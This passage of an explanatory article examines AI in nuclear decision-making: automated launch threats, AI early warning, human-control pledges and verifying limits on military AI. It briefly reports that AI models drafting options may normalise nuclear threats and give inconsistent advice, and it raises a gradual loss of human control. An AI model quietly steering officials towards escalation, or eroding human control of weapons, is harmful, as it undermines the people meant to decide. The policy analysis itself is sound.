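The simulations are more useful for judging the tools that officials might consult. An officer could ask a model to draft options for a minister, who would then decide without knowing how the list was produced. Jensen and colleagues warn that nuclear threats may come to seem normal if they appear regularly on such lists. Two officers who asked the same question could also get very different advice.

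A ministry could reduce these risks by testing the exact system it plans to use, with its own prompts and documents, and running each question many times. It would have to repeat the tests after each update. Developers have already released newer models than the ones these studies tested.

### Would an automated nuclear threat be more credible?

A government might automate its nuclear forces to frighten an enemy. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on another nuclear power is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out would invite destruction. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. A government that hands control of a nuclear launch to a computer might likewise force its enemy to back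 down.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated nuclear launch system known as Dead Hand. Once switched on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it detected an explosion and couldn't reach them, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who made the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on people who might receive such a threat. They described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, he threatened to order a nuclear response himself. In another, a computer would launch it automatically. The table shows how the automated threat compared with the one under Putin's control.

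| What the researchers asked | 800 members of the British public | 117 British MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Would Russia use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning? | 12.3 percentage points likelier | No significant difference: 39.1% against 38.5% |
| Should Britain ignore the warning? | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Support about 9 points lower |
| Might Russia launch by mistake? | More than 13 points likelier | No significant difference: 28.2% against 26.3% |

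A second survey of about 1,060 members of the public left out the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs' answers matter most because MPs are closest to the people who would decide. Puzzlingly, they thought a launch about equally likely in both cases but were less willing to defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

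The experiment gave automation an advantage it might not have in reality, because participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Like the driver who throws out the steering wheel in Schelling's game, a government that gives up control has to let its adversary see that it has done so. A real government would struggle to prove that its software would launch and that nobody had kept a way to override it.

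Nuclear threats can also contribute to an arms race. In the first survey, support for a significant increase in British defence spending was higher after an explicit threat of either kind than after a vague warning. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automated launch systems, but they warn that some leaders may be tempted by them.

### How AI could make a crisis safer

The strongest case for AI in nuclear affairs is better warning of an attack. In a few minutes, software can compare far more radar and satellite data than a person can. It might distinguish sunlight on clouds from a missile launch, or detect a real attack sooner, giving leaders more time.

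Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 in a given year, and the system catches every attack but gives one false alarm every ten years. Any alarm is then about 100 times likelier to be false than real. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, an alarm would still be about ten times likelier to be false. That would be a great improvement, as long as the officers on duty didn't respond by trusting every alarm. Developers also have no real nuclear attacks to train the software on.

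AI might also strengthen deterrence. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system, because new missiles leave little time to react. If retaliation is certain, an enemy gains nothing by striking first. But a system built to guarantee retaliation would also retaliate in response to a false alarm. Even writers who are fairly optimistic about AI, such as Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, want a human to decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

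Autonomy is better used for conventional deterrence. Cheap drones can help a small country inflict heavy losses on an invader without threatening anybody's nuclear forces. Neighbours may still worry that the drones could be used to attack them, so the drones' range and numbers matter.

Better software could prevent some targeting mistakes too. A program could compare every target file with recent images and stop a strike when a building's use seemed to have changed. This would guard against the kind of outdated intelligence that officials have blamed for the Minab strike. Armed forces could also use AI to find weaknesses in their own command networks before an enemy does. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system did so. Any new software in such a system would need protection from hacking.

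### Keeping humans in control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have now said something similar.

Governments that promise to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands give up little, since hardly anyone wants a computer to start a nuclear war. The promise is still useful because it gives officials a reason to reject a proposal for automatic launch, but it covers only the final decision. A president could keep full control of the launch order and still rely on AI for the warning of an attack, the estimate of the enemy's intentions and the list of options. A more useful agreement would also require a source of warning that doesn't depend on the same software.

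Governments have held separate talks on autonomous weapons without nuclear warheads in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The first decade of talks produced general principles but no binding rules. An expert group then worked on the elements of a possible agreement and was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single state that wants these weapons can block a ban.

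Governments can take more modest steps without a treaty, such as confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what anyone may own. Fujimoto and Benz think these measures may suit military AI better for now, because many governments are still working out what they want from it. Two rivals could announce large drone exercises in advance, explain how they test autonomous systems and keep a line open for reporting malfunctions. In Payne's game, only one side knew when an escalation was accidental, and a trusted hotline could ease that sort of problem.

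Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to disclose which autonomous weapons they deploy and how autonomous each one is. They complain that the term "human in the loop" now covers even a person who presses a button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why. An enemy could exploit some of these details, so governments would probably begin by disclosing general rules and past incidents. Even this limited disclosure would help a rival tell a malfunctioning drone from a deliberate attack.

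### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

A limit on weapons needs a way to detect violations. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, without opening the missiles.

Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable physical sign. Two drones that look identical may run different software, and their owner can change it after the inspectors leave. Reading the software wouldn't be enough either, because researchers can't yet examine a large neural network and prove how it will behave in a war. An army would also hesitate to hand over a model that might reveal its tactics. Private companies develop much of the technology, often for civilian customers, and may have changed it several times before diplomats finish negotiating.

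The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. Like AI research, biological research is dual-use and spread among many laboratories and companies, and after decades of negotiation the treaty still has no formal verification system.

One approach, described by Aarne and Petrie, is to attach a secure processor to an AI chip, which could prove how the chip has been used or block forbidden uses. Rival states would have to trust the design and watch the factories. If someone had secretly added 1,000 altered chips to the supply and inspectors tested one in every 1,000 chips at random, the inspectors would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

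The method suits data centres better than weapons. Aarne and Petrie call its use in drones "quite speculative", and ask how a chip could check a rule such as keeping a human in control, and what would stop an army from replacing the chip once a war began. Small drones need so little computing power that ordinary chips might be enough.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading part in solving these problems alongside arms control specialists. They propose research on these questions:

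- Which military abilities are dangerous enough to limit, and how could an inspector test for them?
- Does the computing power behind a military system predict its risks well enough to be worth capping?
- How can rivals cooperate when each also uses AI to negotiate or plan?
- How could anyone measure a gradual loss of human control?

The Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, are a model for involving AI researchers in arms control. AI researchers are well placed to tell diplomats when a proposed rule is impossible to test. They can say less about what a government would give up in return for a limit, or whether it can safely reveal a weakness. Some would also face pressure to be less open about their research because of military work.

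Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge critics who say that inspections can expose weaknesses to an enemy and that treaties don't remove the conflicts that make states arm. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, although the two countries had decades of experience in checking such limits. Better technical methods for verification can't create the political will for a treaty, but they take years to develop. Inspectors would not yet know what to measure if the United States and China decided tomorrow to limit autonomous weapons.
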